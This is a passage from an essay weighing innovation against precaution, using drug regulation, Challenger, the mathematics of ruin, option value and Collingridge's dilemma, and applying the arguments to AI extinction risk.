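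Thierer later conceded, in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017), that the precautionary principle is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he applied his default to AI and cited the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation had ruined the "learning curve" in nuclear power and advanced aviation. Two critics, Rosner and Bakir, reject the choice between innovation and regulation as a false one in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* (Emotional AI Lab). When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, a commentary from the think tank AEI (2024) used Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* to question whether a government committee could choose the right safety measures. OpenAI has defended the gradual release of its systems on similar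 grounds.

### What a stricter drug law cost

Medicine offers better evidence than most fields on the harm caused by delay, because researchers can count new drugs and estimate how many people they help. A 1938 US law required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress began to require them to prove, before selling a drug, that it also worked.

The economist Sam Peltzman asked whether the new requirement was worth having. In his figures, firms introduced about 42 new chemical entities a year (drugs with a single active compound that nobody had sold before) from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He compared the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs with the benefit they lost because useful drugs never arrived. He measured that lost benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they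 pay. He supplemented these estimates with experts' ratings of drugs.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, concluded that the lost benefits greatly exceeded the savings, with a net effect on patients equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending. By 1976 manufacturers were also spending an estimated $24 million to develop a new drug, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s, according to a paper from the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation.

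The main dispute is over how much of the decline the law caused. Chemists may have already found many of the easier drugs, and the thalidomide disaster of 1961 probably would have made companies and doctors more careful even without the law. To separate these influences, other economists compared the United States with Britain, where the 1962 law did not apply. They found that drug research became less productive in Britain too, although the American decline was steeper. Some of the fall in new drugs therefore probably had other causes, but the law seems to have contributed a good deal.

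A separate problem is that Peltzman measured benefit by consumer surplus, which assumes that buyers can tell what a product is worth to them. Patients usually can't judge whether a drug works, and in 1962 their doctors often relied on the manufacturers' claims. If buyers overrated the drugs, their willingness to pay overstates what they lost. Peltzman used the expert ratings partly to meet this objection, but a count of new drugs and their sales still gives only a rough idea of lives saved. According to a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive, policymakers gave such studies an "exceedingly chilly reception". That reception is not evidence against Peltzman's estimate, and regulators who reject it still need one of their own.

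### How strict a drug trial should be

Peltzman judged one law as a whole. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked the narrower question of how much evidence the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, should demand for each disease.

A drug trial can pass a useless drug because the patients who took it happened to do well, or reject a useful one because they happened to do badly. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. A stricter standard lets through fewer useless drugs but rejects more useful ones, unless the researchers recruit more patients, which takes time.

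Isakov and her colleagues estimated the harm from each kind of mistake. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, while rejecting a useful one leaves them with the disease, which is more harmful the more severe the disease is. They took each disease's severity from a national study of illness and death in 2010. For each of 25 deadly diseases, they then calculated the approval standard and trial size that would minimize the total expected harm.

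For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was about 24 to 28 percent, roughly ten times as lenient as the usual one. For prostate cancer, which many patients survive for years, it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, stricter than usual. By this analysis, the FDA demands too much evidence in some cases and too little in others, so a general call for more or less caution would be wrong for one of these two cancers.

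The result depends on the assumptions. The main calculation gives each new drug an even chance of working before its trial starts. If only one candidate in ten worked, and trials detected nine in ten of the working drugs, about 70 percent of the drugs approved at a threshold of 25 percent would be useless. The calculation also measures harm by typical side effects, so it is of little use for judging a drug that does unexpected kinds of severe damage. And a dying patient may reasonably accept a lower standard than a healthy person would want for a sleeping pill.

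### Deaths that vaccines prevented

The COVID-19 vaccines are a striking recent example of what speed can achieve. *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (Oliver Watson and colleagues, 2022) estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021 based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, which are deaths beyond the number expected from earlier years. The study fitted a model of the epidemic to data from 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccination.

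No one can observe the same year without vaccines, so the estimate relies on assumptions about it. Watson and colleagues assumed that people and governments would have behaved as they did. With many more deaths, some people would probably have stayed at home and some governments would have imposed new restrictions, which would have saved lives. The study also left out China. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) assumed that the infection was less deadly and the vaccines less protective, and estimated that vaccination prevented about 2.5 million deaths up to 2024. Even by that lower estimate, a long delay would have led to a great many more deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has applied similar reasoning to deaths that advanced AI might prevent.

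But the vaccines are weaker evidence for skipping safety tests. Pfizer's main trial enrolled more than 40,000 people before regulators authorised its vaccine. Developers saved time largely by overlapping stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, public money and doses would have been wasted. The economic study *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This finding supports quick regulatory work and large financial risks to get a medicine sooner, but it doesn't support releasing untested products.

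### Thalidomide and the victims nobody sees

Thalidomide is the standard example of the harm haste can cause. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, often with shortened or missing limbs, and many died in infancy. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to the deformities.

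The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve the drug because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. She acted under the 1938 law, before Congress required proof that drugs work, so her decision supports safety testing more directly than it supports the later requirement, which Peltzman criticised. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in the 1970s that Peltzman had also weighed the benefit of preventing a thalidomide-like disaster against two more years of testing. The comparison is fair, because extra testing delays every new drug, including the best ones, while only a few would have caused a disaster.

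Voters and politicians rarely make that comparison. Parents of children harmed by thalidomide knew what had caused the harm, and newspapers could print the children's photographs. When a patient dies of heart disease while a useful drug awaits approval, the records list only heart disease as the cause, and her family may never learn that the drug existed. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect a public inquiry, but few people complain when a good drug is delayed.

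Thierer describes such losses using the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between "the seen" and "the unseen." The economics site Econlib (2007) makes the same point about More's principle, arguing that when someone prevents progress, the unseen loss is as real as the losses people see.

However, victims of haste can be just as hard to see. Doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide because the malformations it caused were otherwise very rare. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues (2005) estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Hardly any of those patients could have known that the drug was responsible. People overlook harm that they can find only by comparing large groups, whether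 it comes from a product or from the lack of one. This is a reason to gather better statistics on both kinds of harm, but it doesn't favour speed in general.

### When an error can teach

Regulators did learn from thalidomide, and many countries tightened their rules. Doctors later found that the drug helps patients with leprosy and a bone marrow cancer, as long as nobody takes it during pregnancy. This fits well with Wildavsky's premise that the same objects bring both harm and safety. But regulators took four years to learn the lesson, and they learned it through irrecoverable harm to children.

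A trial makes people safer only if its failure is contained. People also have to notice the failure and trace it to its cause. The harm must be survivable, so that there are still people and a society able to try again. Whoever runs the next trial must remember the lesson and be willing to act on it.

Wildavsky recognised that some errors are not survivable, whereas the case for resilience assumes that something will be left to recover. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that situation, they write, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Similar reasoning underlies the idea of ruin, an outcome that ends a series of gambles, and the value of keeping options open.

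Uncrewed rocket tests usually meet the conditions. SpaceX launched its first rocket, Falcon 1, from a remote Pacific atoll, and the first three flights, between 2006 and 2008, failed. The failures destroyed the rockets and some satellites but injured nobody, and instruments on board recorded what happened. On the third flight, the first stage kept pushing briefly after its engine shut down and struck the second stage just after the two separated. Engineers could have spent years looking for that fault on paper. After the flight, they lengthened the pause before separation, and the next rocket reached orbit less than two months later.

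SpaceX barely survived. Its founder, Elon Musk, has said that it could not have afforded a fourth failure. A firm in the same position with slightly worse luck would have closed, and its knowledge would have been lost. Containment also has limits. In early 2025, two test flights of SpaceX's much larger Starship broke up and scattered debris over the Caribbean region, and air traffic controllers had to delay or divert airliners whose passengers had no part in the experiment. As a rocket grows, a failure that was harmless at an early stage can reach people far away, so engineers have to check the conditions again for each new design.

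### The decision to launch Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The morning was unusually cold, and rubber takes longer to seal a gap when it is cold.

NASA had plenty of warning. After earlier flights, its engineers had repeatedly found that gas had burned the O-rings in the recovered boosters or leaked past them. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and recommended the launch, which went ahead at 36°F (2°C).

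They discussed only the flights on which O-rings had been damaged. Some of those had taken place in warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights, and found damage on all four flights at 65°F or below but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. NASA's earlier flights had produced the information it needed, but nobody had compared the flights that had damage with those that didn't.

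The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, examined how NASA had interpreted the damage. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through, and officials took this to mean that the seal had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never intended the ring to erode at all. He argued that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its builders did not expect the beam to crack. He also found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

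The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records and interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly, and she rejected the popular account that they knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She argued that each time engineers found damage but the shuttle had returned safely, they accepted a little more damage, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. If she is right, more conscientious managers might not have prevented the accident, because the organisation had taught its members to see warnings as signs that the shuttle was safe.

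The burden of proof had also shifted. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, told the commission that in earlier reviews his company had always had to show that the boosters were ready, but that night he felt it had to prove they were not. Thiokol's engineers had reasons to worry but no proof, since nobody had launched a shuttle in such cold. Thierer and More place a similar burden on people who want to restrict a technology. That rule may be reasonable for a taxi app, whose faults a regulator can correct later, but if a shuttle's fault can be proved only by flying it, the crew could die before anyone corrects it.

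NASA redesigned the joint and resumed flights in 1988. In February 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam damaged the wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The board that investigated the accident concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational failures behind Challenger. NASA lost two of the 135 shuttle missions it flew before retiring the fleet in 2011, or about 1 in 68.

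## Recoverable and irrecoverable harm

NASA made changes and flew again after each of its two shuttle disasters, but the disasters killed fourteen astronauts. Anyone who calls a harm recoverable therefore has to specify who would recover from it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, even an hour spent in a queue, because time runs in one direction. The word is useful only with a narrower meaning, and he describes two. An act may be irreversible because it takes away flexibility that people would want later, once they know more, or because it destroys something irreplaceable, as when a species dies out.

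Reversibility also comes in degrees. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, measures it by how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could undo it if they tried. By that standard, most harms are partly reversible. A polluted lake may clear in thirty years, but that is a long time for a village that depends on fishing. The least reversible harms leave nobody able to try again, and their risks need to be calculated differently.

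### How small risks of ruin add up

A gambler who has lost his last coin has reached ruin. He must leave the table, however good the next bet would have been.

Suppose that each trial of a technology carries the same chance p of ruin, whatever the results of the others. The chance of surviving one trial is 1 − p, and the chances multiply, so the chance of surviving n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 percent, the chance of surviving ten trials is about 82 percent. It falls to 50.3 percent for 34 trials and 49.3 percent for 35, so ruin is more likely than survival over 35 or more trials.

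The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) applies this reasoning to AI in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He begins with what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction he would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson's is 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If 2 percent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 too, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. He concludes that after a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

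Recoverable harm does not build up in this way. If each release has a 2 percent chance of causing an outage that costs a company $1 million, the company should expect to lose about $700,000 over 35 releases. Profits from the other releases can cover that loss, whereas ruin also wipes out the profits that would have come later.

The formula assumes that every release carries the same risk and that the trials are independent. If engineers learn enough from each release to halve the risk of the next one, a series that starts at 2 percent has a total risk of just under 4 percent, however long it continues. If each new system is more dangerous than the last, the total rises faster than the formula predicts. The trials may also be linked. Suppose experts think there is a 2 percent chance that every system of a certain type is deadly, and a 98 percent chance that none is. The first release then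 shows which is true, and the next thirty-four add no risk. Some of the doubt about AI is probably of this kind. But a new model may have abilities that earlier models lacked, and then the earlier releases are only weak evidence that it is safe.

By the same arithmetic, a short run of successes proves little. The shuttle flew 24 missions without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. A vehicle with the shuttle's eventual loss rate of 1 in 68 would get through 24 flights about 70 percent of the time, so NASA's record in 1986 was little help in distinguishing that rate from the 1 in 100,000 that its managers believed. When the loss in question is ruin, anyone who can still point to a record has by definition not yet suffered it.

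### Risk per release and risk per month

Counting releases may also be the wrong way to measure exposure. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two sources of danger from AI. "Step hazard" comes from advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. "State hazard" comes from operating a system of a given ability and accumulates for as long as the system runs. If a company takes twice as long to make the same advance, the step hazard is unchanged, but the state hazard accumulates for longer. Going slower therefore improves safety only if people use the extra time to reduce the danger.

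In Gan's model, companies use a pause for safety research. His numerical scenario requires the hazard of the final system to fall by a factor of about 57, which takes at least 17 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety. The scenario relies on one forecasting group's judgments, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides little, a pause of a few months would achieve little.

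Small monthly risks add up just as small risks per release do. Gan calculates that a risk of 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent over a year. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgments he uses, gives a larger example in *How to pace the US frontier*. It suggests, for illustration, that the American government could forbid each frontier developer to incur more than a 1 percent existential risk per month. With three such companies, this corresponds to a roughly 40 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control during the most dangerous period of development, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The group calls this limit "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours.

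These percentages are guesses, and other forecasters would choose much lower ones, but the proposal's case for estimating risk in advance does not depend on them. Regulators usually judge a safety regime by its results, but they cannot do so when a single failure would be irreversible and unacceptable. AI Futures Project therefore wants independent assessors to estimate the risk of each period before it begins. Companies would press those assessors for favourable estimates, as the group acknowledges, and there would be no past disaster to prove an assessor wrong.

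### Why an average can mislead

A series of attractive bets can end badly even if no single bet is ruinous. The physicist Ole Peters has built a theory of decisions around this possibility, and *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) describes the theory's standard example. A player repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads increases her wealth by 50 percent, and tails reduces it by 40 percent. On average, a toss increases her wealth by 5 percent, so anyone who looks only at expected value will keep playing.

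Suppose she starts with $100. After two tosses she is equally likely to have $225, $90, $90 or $36. The average is $110.25, but she has lost money in three of the four cases. One head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. In a long series the heads and tails roughly balance, so she loses about 10 percent every two tosses, or 5 percent a toss. After 100 tosses the average over a very large number of players is more than $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents. Only about 14 percent of players are ahead, and a small number of them hold nearly all the money.

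Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that one person should not judge a gamble by its average result over many players, because she cannot draw on the others' winnings. They propose judging it by how fast it makes her own wealth grow over time. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) applies the same method to the old puzzle of why sensible people would pay very little for a ticket in a lottery whose expected winnings are infinite.

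Economists can reply that the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli solved this problem in 1738. He proposed that people value each doubling of their wealth equally, and anyone who does so will refuse the coin toss. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that Bernoulli's rule gives the right answer for gambles that multiply wealth, but they explain it by how wealth changes over time rather than by psychology. Under either explanation, a person who stakes her whole fortune on every favourable toss will almost certainly end up poor.

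There are two ways to make the coin toss worth playing. If thousands of players pool their money after every toss and share it equally, each of them gains close to 5 percent a toss. A player on her own can stake a quarter of her wealth each time, which makes it grow by about 0.6 percent a toss. Investors in new companies do both by spreading small stakes over many firms. Humanity as a whole has nobody to pool its losses with, and it can take small stakes only in technologies whose dangers shrink when people use less of them.

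### Taleb's argument from systemic ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader known for his books on rare events, bases a rule for public policy on the mathematics of ruin. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis when harm stays local and people can recover from it. They would forbid an action that might ruin a whole society or ecosystem unless scientists were nearly certain that it was safe.

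They reach this rule in two steps. First, someone who keeps taking a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin, on the same reasoning each time, will eventually be ruined with a probability that approaches 1. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. Second, they measure harm by multiplying how much is destroyed by how long the destruction lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so on this measure its harm is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

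Taleb and colleagues judge whether a technology could cause ruin mainly by whether its harm can spread. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but her mistake does not kill other pedestrians, and it may even make them more careful. The total harm from such accidents is the sum of many small events. In a tightly connected system, one event can outweigh all the others combined, as the financial crisis of 2008 did after two decades of calm figures. Taleb and colleagues therefore allow nuclear power in small quantities, because a meltdown damages one region, and they exempt vaccines. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and spread in ways that nobody can undo.

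This still allows plenty of innovation. They write that progress has always come from tinkering with bounded mistakes, where local failures provide information, a view that Wildavsky could have accepted. They also answer people who cite the weakness of scientific models as a reason for less caution. If a model of the climate or an ecosystem is unreliable, extreme outcomes become more likely than the model predicts, so doubt about the model is a reason for more caution.

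The infinite loss is the weakest part of the argument. It makes it impossible to rank two options that both carry some chance of ruin, and nearly every option does. Häggström thinks that even crossing a street has a chance greater than 10⁻³⁰ of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he mentions the wrong turn in Sarajevo that helped to start the First World War. Taleb and colleagues reply that the Earth has survived trillions of small variations, so people can treat such risks as practically zero. That is sensible, but it relies on the size of the probability, which the infinite loss was supposed to make irrelevant. The first step has a similar gap, because it leaves out how soon ruin would come. At a risk of one in ten thousand a year, people would have an even chance of surviving for about 6,900 years, which is ample time to abandon the technology or make it safer.

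Another objection is that Taleb and colleagues look at only one side of the comparison. *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) endorses the writer Stuart Hayashi's complaint that their case resembles an experiment without a control group. The relevant risk is marginal, the danger that modified crops add to what other methods of plant breeding would cause anyway. Taleb and colleagues do discuss one alternative, the risk of famine without such crops. They compare the appeal to famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and say that better economic and agricultural policies would relieve hunger. This answer works if those policies are available, but not if the alternative also carries a chance of ruin.

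Other critics doubt that modified crops meet Taleb's own standard. David Ropeik, who writes about how people perceive risk, looked for evidence that the crops might cause total irreversible ruin and found mainly speculation and some suspect studies, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*. The site favours agricultural biotechnology, but the criticism is fair. Taleb's rule requires that a change could both spread and be ruinous, and a gene crossing into wild plants is evidence only that it can spread. If Taleb is wrong about crops, that does not refute his general argument, which may apply better to something else, such as an engineered virus.

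An opinion piece in the South African Daily Maverick (2019) argues, as Wildavsky did, that precaution ignores lost benefits and that nobody can prove the absence of danger. The first objection does not apply to Taleb's version of precaution, which leaves cars and medicines to ordinary risk management. The second is stronger. An inventor can often show that any harm would stay local, which is easier than showing that there will be none. But even local containment may be impossible to prove for an organism that reproduces or software that can copy itself.

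The blog post *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019), which draws on the physicist David Deutsch, goes furthest. It argues that human knowledge is full of errors and nobody can know in advance how large the consequences of an error will be, so a rule against large mistakes is useless and the only protection is to become faster at solving problems. The post is right that a society which stopped inventing would have no defence against a new plague or an approaching asteroid. But fast problem-solving protects only people who survive the error long enough to work on it. People also know something about how large an error could be, for example that someone who alters a contagious virus has more reason to fear a disaster than someone who alters a website.

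### What it is worth to wait

According to the argument from ruin, people should avoid some actions altogether. Economists have a different reason for caution, which applies to much smaller losses and does not depend on infinite values. If people cannot reverse an action but may learn more about it later, waiting has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until they know more.

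*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) develops the idea for decisions about nature. Suppose a government can build on a tract of wild land now or later. If it builds now and then learns that the land was worth more untouched, it cannot restore the land, but if it waits and learns the opposite, it can still build. Arrow and Fisher showed that a government that accounts for this will build less at first than one that only compares average benefits, even if it is not averse to risk. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

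The effect can be large. Suppose a new system would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two years, but has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden danger. If it does, it causes a loss of 150 in the second year instead of the benefit. Nobody can withdraw the system after deploying it.

If a company deploys the system now, it gains 10 in the first year. In the second year it has a 90 percent chance of gaining another 10, worth 9 on average, and a 10 percent chance of losing 150, worth −15. The expected total is 4. A company that compares this with never deploying, which is worth 0, will go ahead.

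Now suppose that outside research will reveal any danger by the end of the first year. A company that waits deploys the system in the second year only if it is safe, which is worth 9 on average. Waiting gives up the first year's 10 but avoids an expected loss of 15, so it is better than deploying immediately by 5.

The result changes if people can discover the danger only by using the system. After a year of waiting, the company would know no more than before, and a late deployment would be worth 9 − 15, or −6. The company would do better not to deploy at all, so waiting is worth 0. The OECD's account of option value also requires an opportunity to learn, along with uncertainty and an irreversible step.

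The company might instead try the system at one-tenth of full scale for a year, find out whether it is dangerous, and expand only if it is safe. The trial brings a benefit of 1 in the first year. If the possible loss also falls to a tenth, the trial is worth 8.5, nearly as much as waiting for someone else to find out. If the possible loss remains 150, the trial is worth −5.

| What the company does in year one | Expected value |
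|---|---|
| Deploys fully | 10 + 9 − 15 = 4 |
| Waits, and outside research reveals any danger | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Waits, and learns nothing | 0 |
| Runs a one-tenth trial, and the loss shrinks to 15 | 1 + 9 − 1.5 = 8.5 |
| Runs a one-tenth trial, and the loss stays at 150 | 1 + 9 − 15 = −5 |

Wildavsky's advice to take the unknown in small doses works for heaters, because fewer faulty heaters do less damage. It does not help with a contagious virus, because a single laboratory leak could start the same pandemic as a hundred leaks. A small trial with such a virus therefore carries the full danger but provides only a fraction of the benefit.

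Caution can also be a mistake in this example. If the possible loss were less than 100 instead of 150, the company should deploy at once, even though waiting would reveal the danger. With the original loss of 150, waiting is better only if the chance that outside research settles the question is more than about 44 percent. If use is the only source of knowledge and a trial is as dangerous as full deployment, full deployment has the highest expected value, at 4. Giving up the system has a higher expected value only if the loss exceeds 190. A critic may still refuse the bet because a loss of 150 would be ruin, but she then also relies on the argument about ruin, because the calculation counts only two years of gains and losses and omits everything that ruin would prevent afterwards.

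### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Whether to delay a dangerous technology therefore depends partly on how people learn about it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies a case in which society learns about the risks as time passes, and finds that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If people learn mainly by using the technology, the same reasoning can favour early adoption, particularly where they can still withdraw it.

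Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to expand a technology and can never reduce it. The company may take a larger share of the benefits than of the harm, so it is inclined to expand too far. The regulator does not know what the company will learn or how unequal those shares are. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee for society is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on expansion that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A company that likes risk will stay below the cap only if it has a reason to be careful, and then society also gains from its restraint.

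This is a precise argument for going step by step, but it depends heavily on the model's assumption that a dangerous technology does hardly any harm when people use hardly any of it. That assumption fits the trial worth 8.5 in the example above and excludes the trial worth −5. A speed limit gives much less protection against a system whose first copy could do all the damage.

Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, also judge that the pause in AI development requested by a 2023 open letter looks premature in hindsight. They say that stronger systems had done no significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal, which is an example of learning by doing. But a short period without catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk was low, and the letter's signatories did not have that evidence in 2023.

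Physicists faced the problem in an extreme form during the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. As Häggström recounts, some of them wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. A smaller bomb that ignited the air would have been just as deadly, so calculation was the only safe way to find out. Their calculations made the disaster look very unlikely, and the army tested the bomb in July 1945. In a report dated 1946, three of the physicists still called further work on the question "highly desirable". Scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people who approved the test were less certain, and they could not use the test to become more certain without running the risk.

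### Delay is also irreversible

People who favour speed can also appeal to irreversibility. A patient who dies this year cannot benefit from a medicine that arrives next year, and no later success can compensate her. If irreversible harm deserves special weight, advocates of delay have to give that weight to her death as well.

The objection is correct about her death, and it exposes a common mistake in arguments for caution, treating waiting as a neutral state from which people can always resume. In the worked example, the company that waited gave up 10 units in the first year. Its owners may make up that loss later if the units are profits, but nobody can if they are lives.

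However, option value depends on whether people can still choose after a loss, which is possible even when the loss is permanent. When a government delays a medicine and patients die, the survivors can see that the delay was a mistake, release the medicine and save the next patients. After human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake or to be saved. Taleb and colleagues rely on a similar distinction when they say that individuals are mortal, while a society can try to last indefinitely.

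The patient may not be persuaded, since her own future is over either way, and it is hard to tell her that a society's survival matters more than hers. Both harms are irreversible, so irreversibility alone cannot justify that claim, but two other considerations could. One is the number of people at stake on each side, which for AI requires estimating how many people would die during a delay. The other is whether the loss of future generations counts, which philosophers dispute.

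Delay can also close off choices for a whole society. According to the forum post on option value, a postponed action often brings smaller benefits and sometimes misses its moment. A less careful rival may take the lead while a country waits, or a plague may arrive before the technology that would have stopped it. Aaronson defends his 2 percent partly on these grounds, because so much else threatens humanity and advanced AI might remove some of those threats. When waiting also risks ruin, the formula for survival applies to both waiting and proceeding, and the better policy is the one with the lower total risk. Anyone who makes this case for speed needs evidence that the technology would reduce other dangers by more than the danger it adds.

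### Collingridge's dilemma

People can also lose the chance to choose without deciding to give it up. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

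Leaded petrol followed this pattern. American companies began to sell it in 1923, because a lead compound made engines run smoothly. Some workers who handled the compound died the following year, and some doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public, but nobody had measured the effect of small doses over many years. By the 1970s scientists had much better evidence, but carmakers had designed engines, and oil companies had built refineries, around the additive. This made leaded petrol hard to remove, although no government had ever decided that it should be. The United States did not end its sale for ordinary road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to do so, stopped in 2021.

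The dilemma weakens the case both for delaying a technology until its effects are known and for allowing it and correcting it later. Many effects appear only with wide use, so a government that waits for knowledge may never get it. If the government allows the technology first, it may find that it has lost the power to correct it. Even software that a company could switch off in a minute becomes difficult to withdraw once hospitals and banks depend on it.

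Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they can monitor and correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available so that they can switch if they have made a mistake, rather than count on better forecasting to solve the problem. With leaded petrol, this would have meant funding long-term health studies in the 1920s and keeping other fuel additives in production. His advice suits harm that builds up slowly and leaves time to respond. If the first serious error could be irrecoverable, monitoring would reveal it too late, and people would have to rely on theory, contained tests, and milder failures in similar systems.

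## How much weight a possible catastrophe should get

People may get some idea of how likely a catastrophe is from theory, contained tests and milder failures. They still have to decide how much a small chance of one should count against a large and probable benefit. Philosophers and economists have proposed several conflicting rules for this.

A made-up case makes them easier to compare. Suppose a company can release a technology that has a 99 percent chance of bringing a benefit worth 10 and a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which counts as a loss of 600. If the company doesn't release it, nothing changes and the value is 0.

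### Expected value and the size of the loss

The best-known rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Releasing the technology is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 600, or 3.9, so by this rule the company should go ahead. A catastrophe counts only in proportion to its size and probability. The answer therefore depends heavily on the size of the loss, and if it were greater than 990 instead of 600, the company should keep the technology to itself.

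Even counting only the 8 billion people now alive, Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of an AI model killing everyone comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a great many for a single product. He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the deaths are only a small part of what would be lost in human extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. He expected most people to hold the opposite view.

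Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, compares the years of human life lost in a war that kills 99 percent of people with the years lost if the last 1 percent die too. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, peace leads to 10 billion billion years of human life. The 99 percent war loses just under 8,000 billion of those years if the survivors restore the population within a thousand years. Killing the last 1 percent loses more than 9 billion billion, over a million times as much. By the same arithmetic, a donation that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million billion would add about 9,000 expected years of life, while a donation with a 90 percent chance of saving ten children from malaria would add 630.

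Someone who holds the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on existing people, will reject this arithmetic. With 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99 percent of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. Extinction is therefore about 1 percent worse than the 99 percent war on the person-affecting view, but more than a million times worse on Parfit's view. We can't settle which view is right by estimating probabilities.

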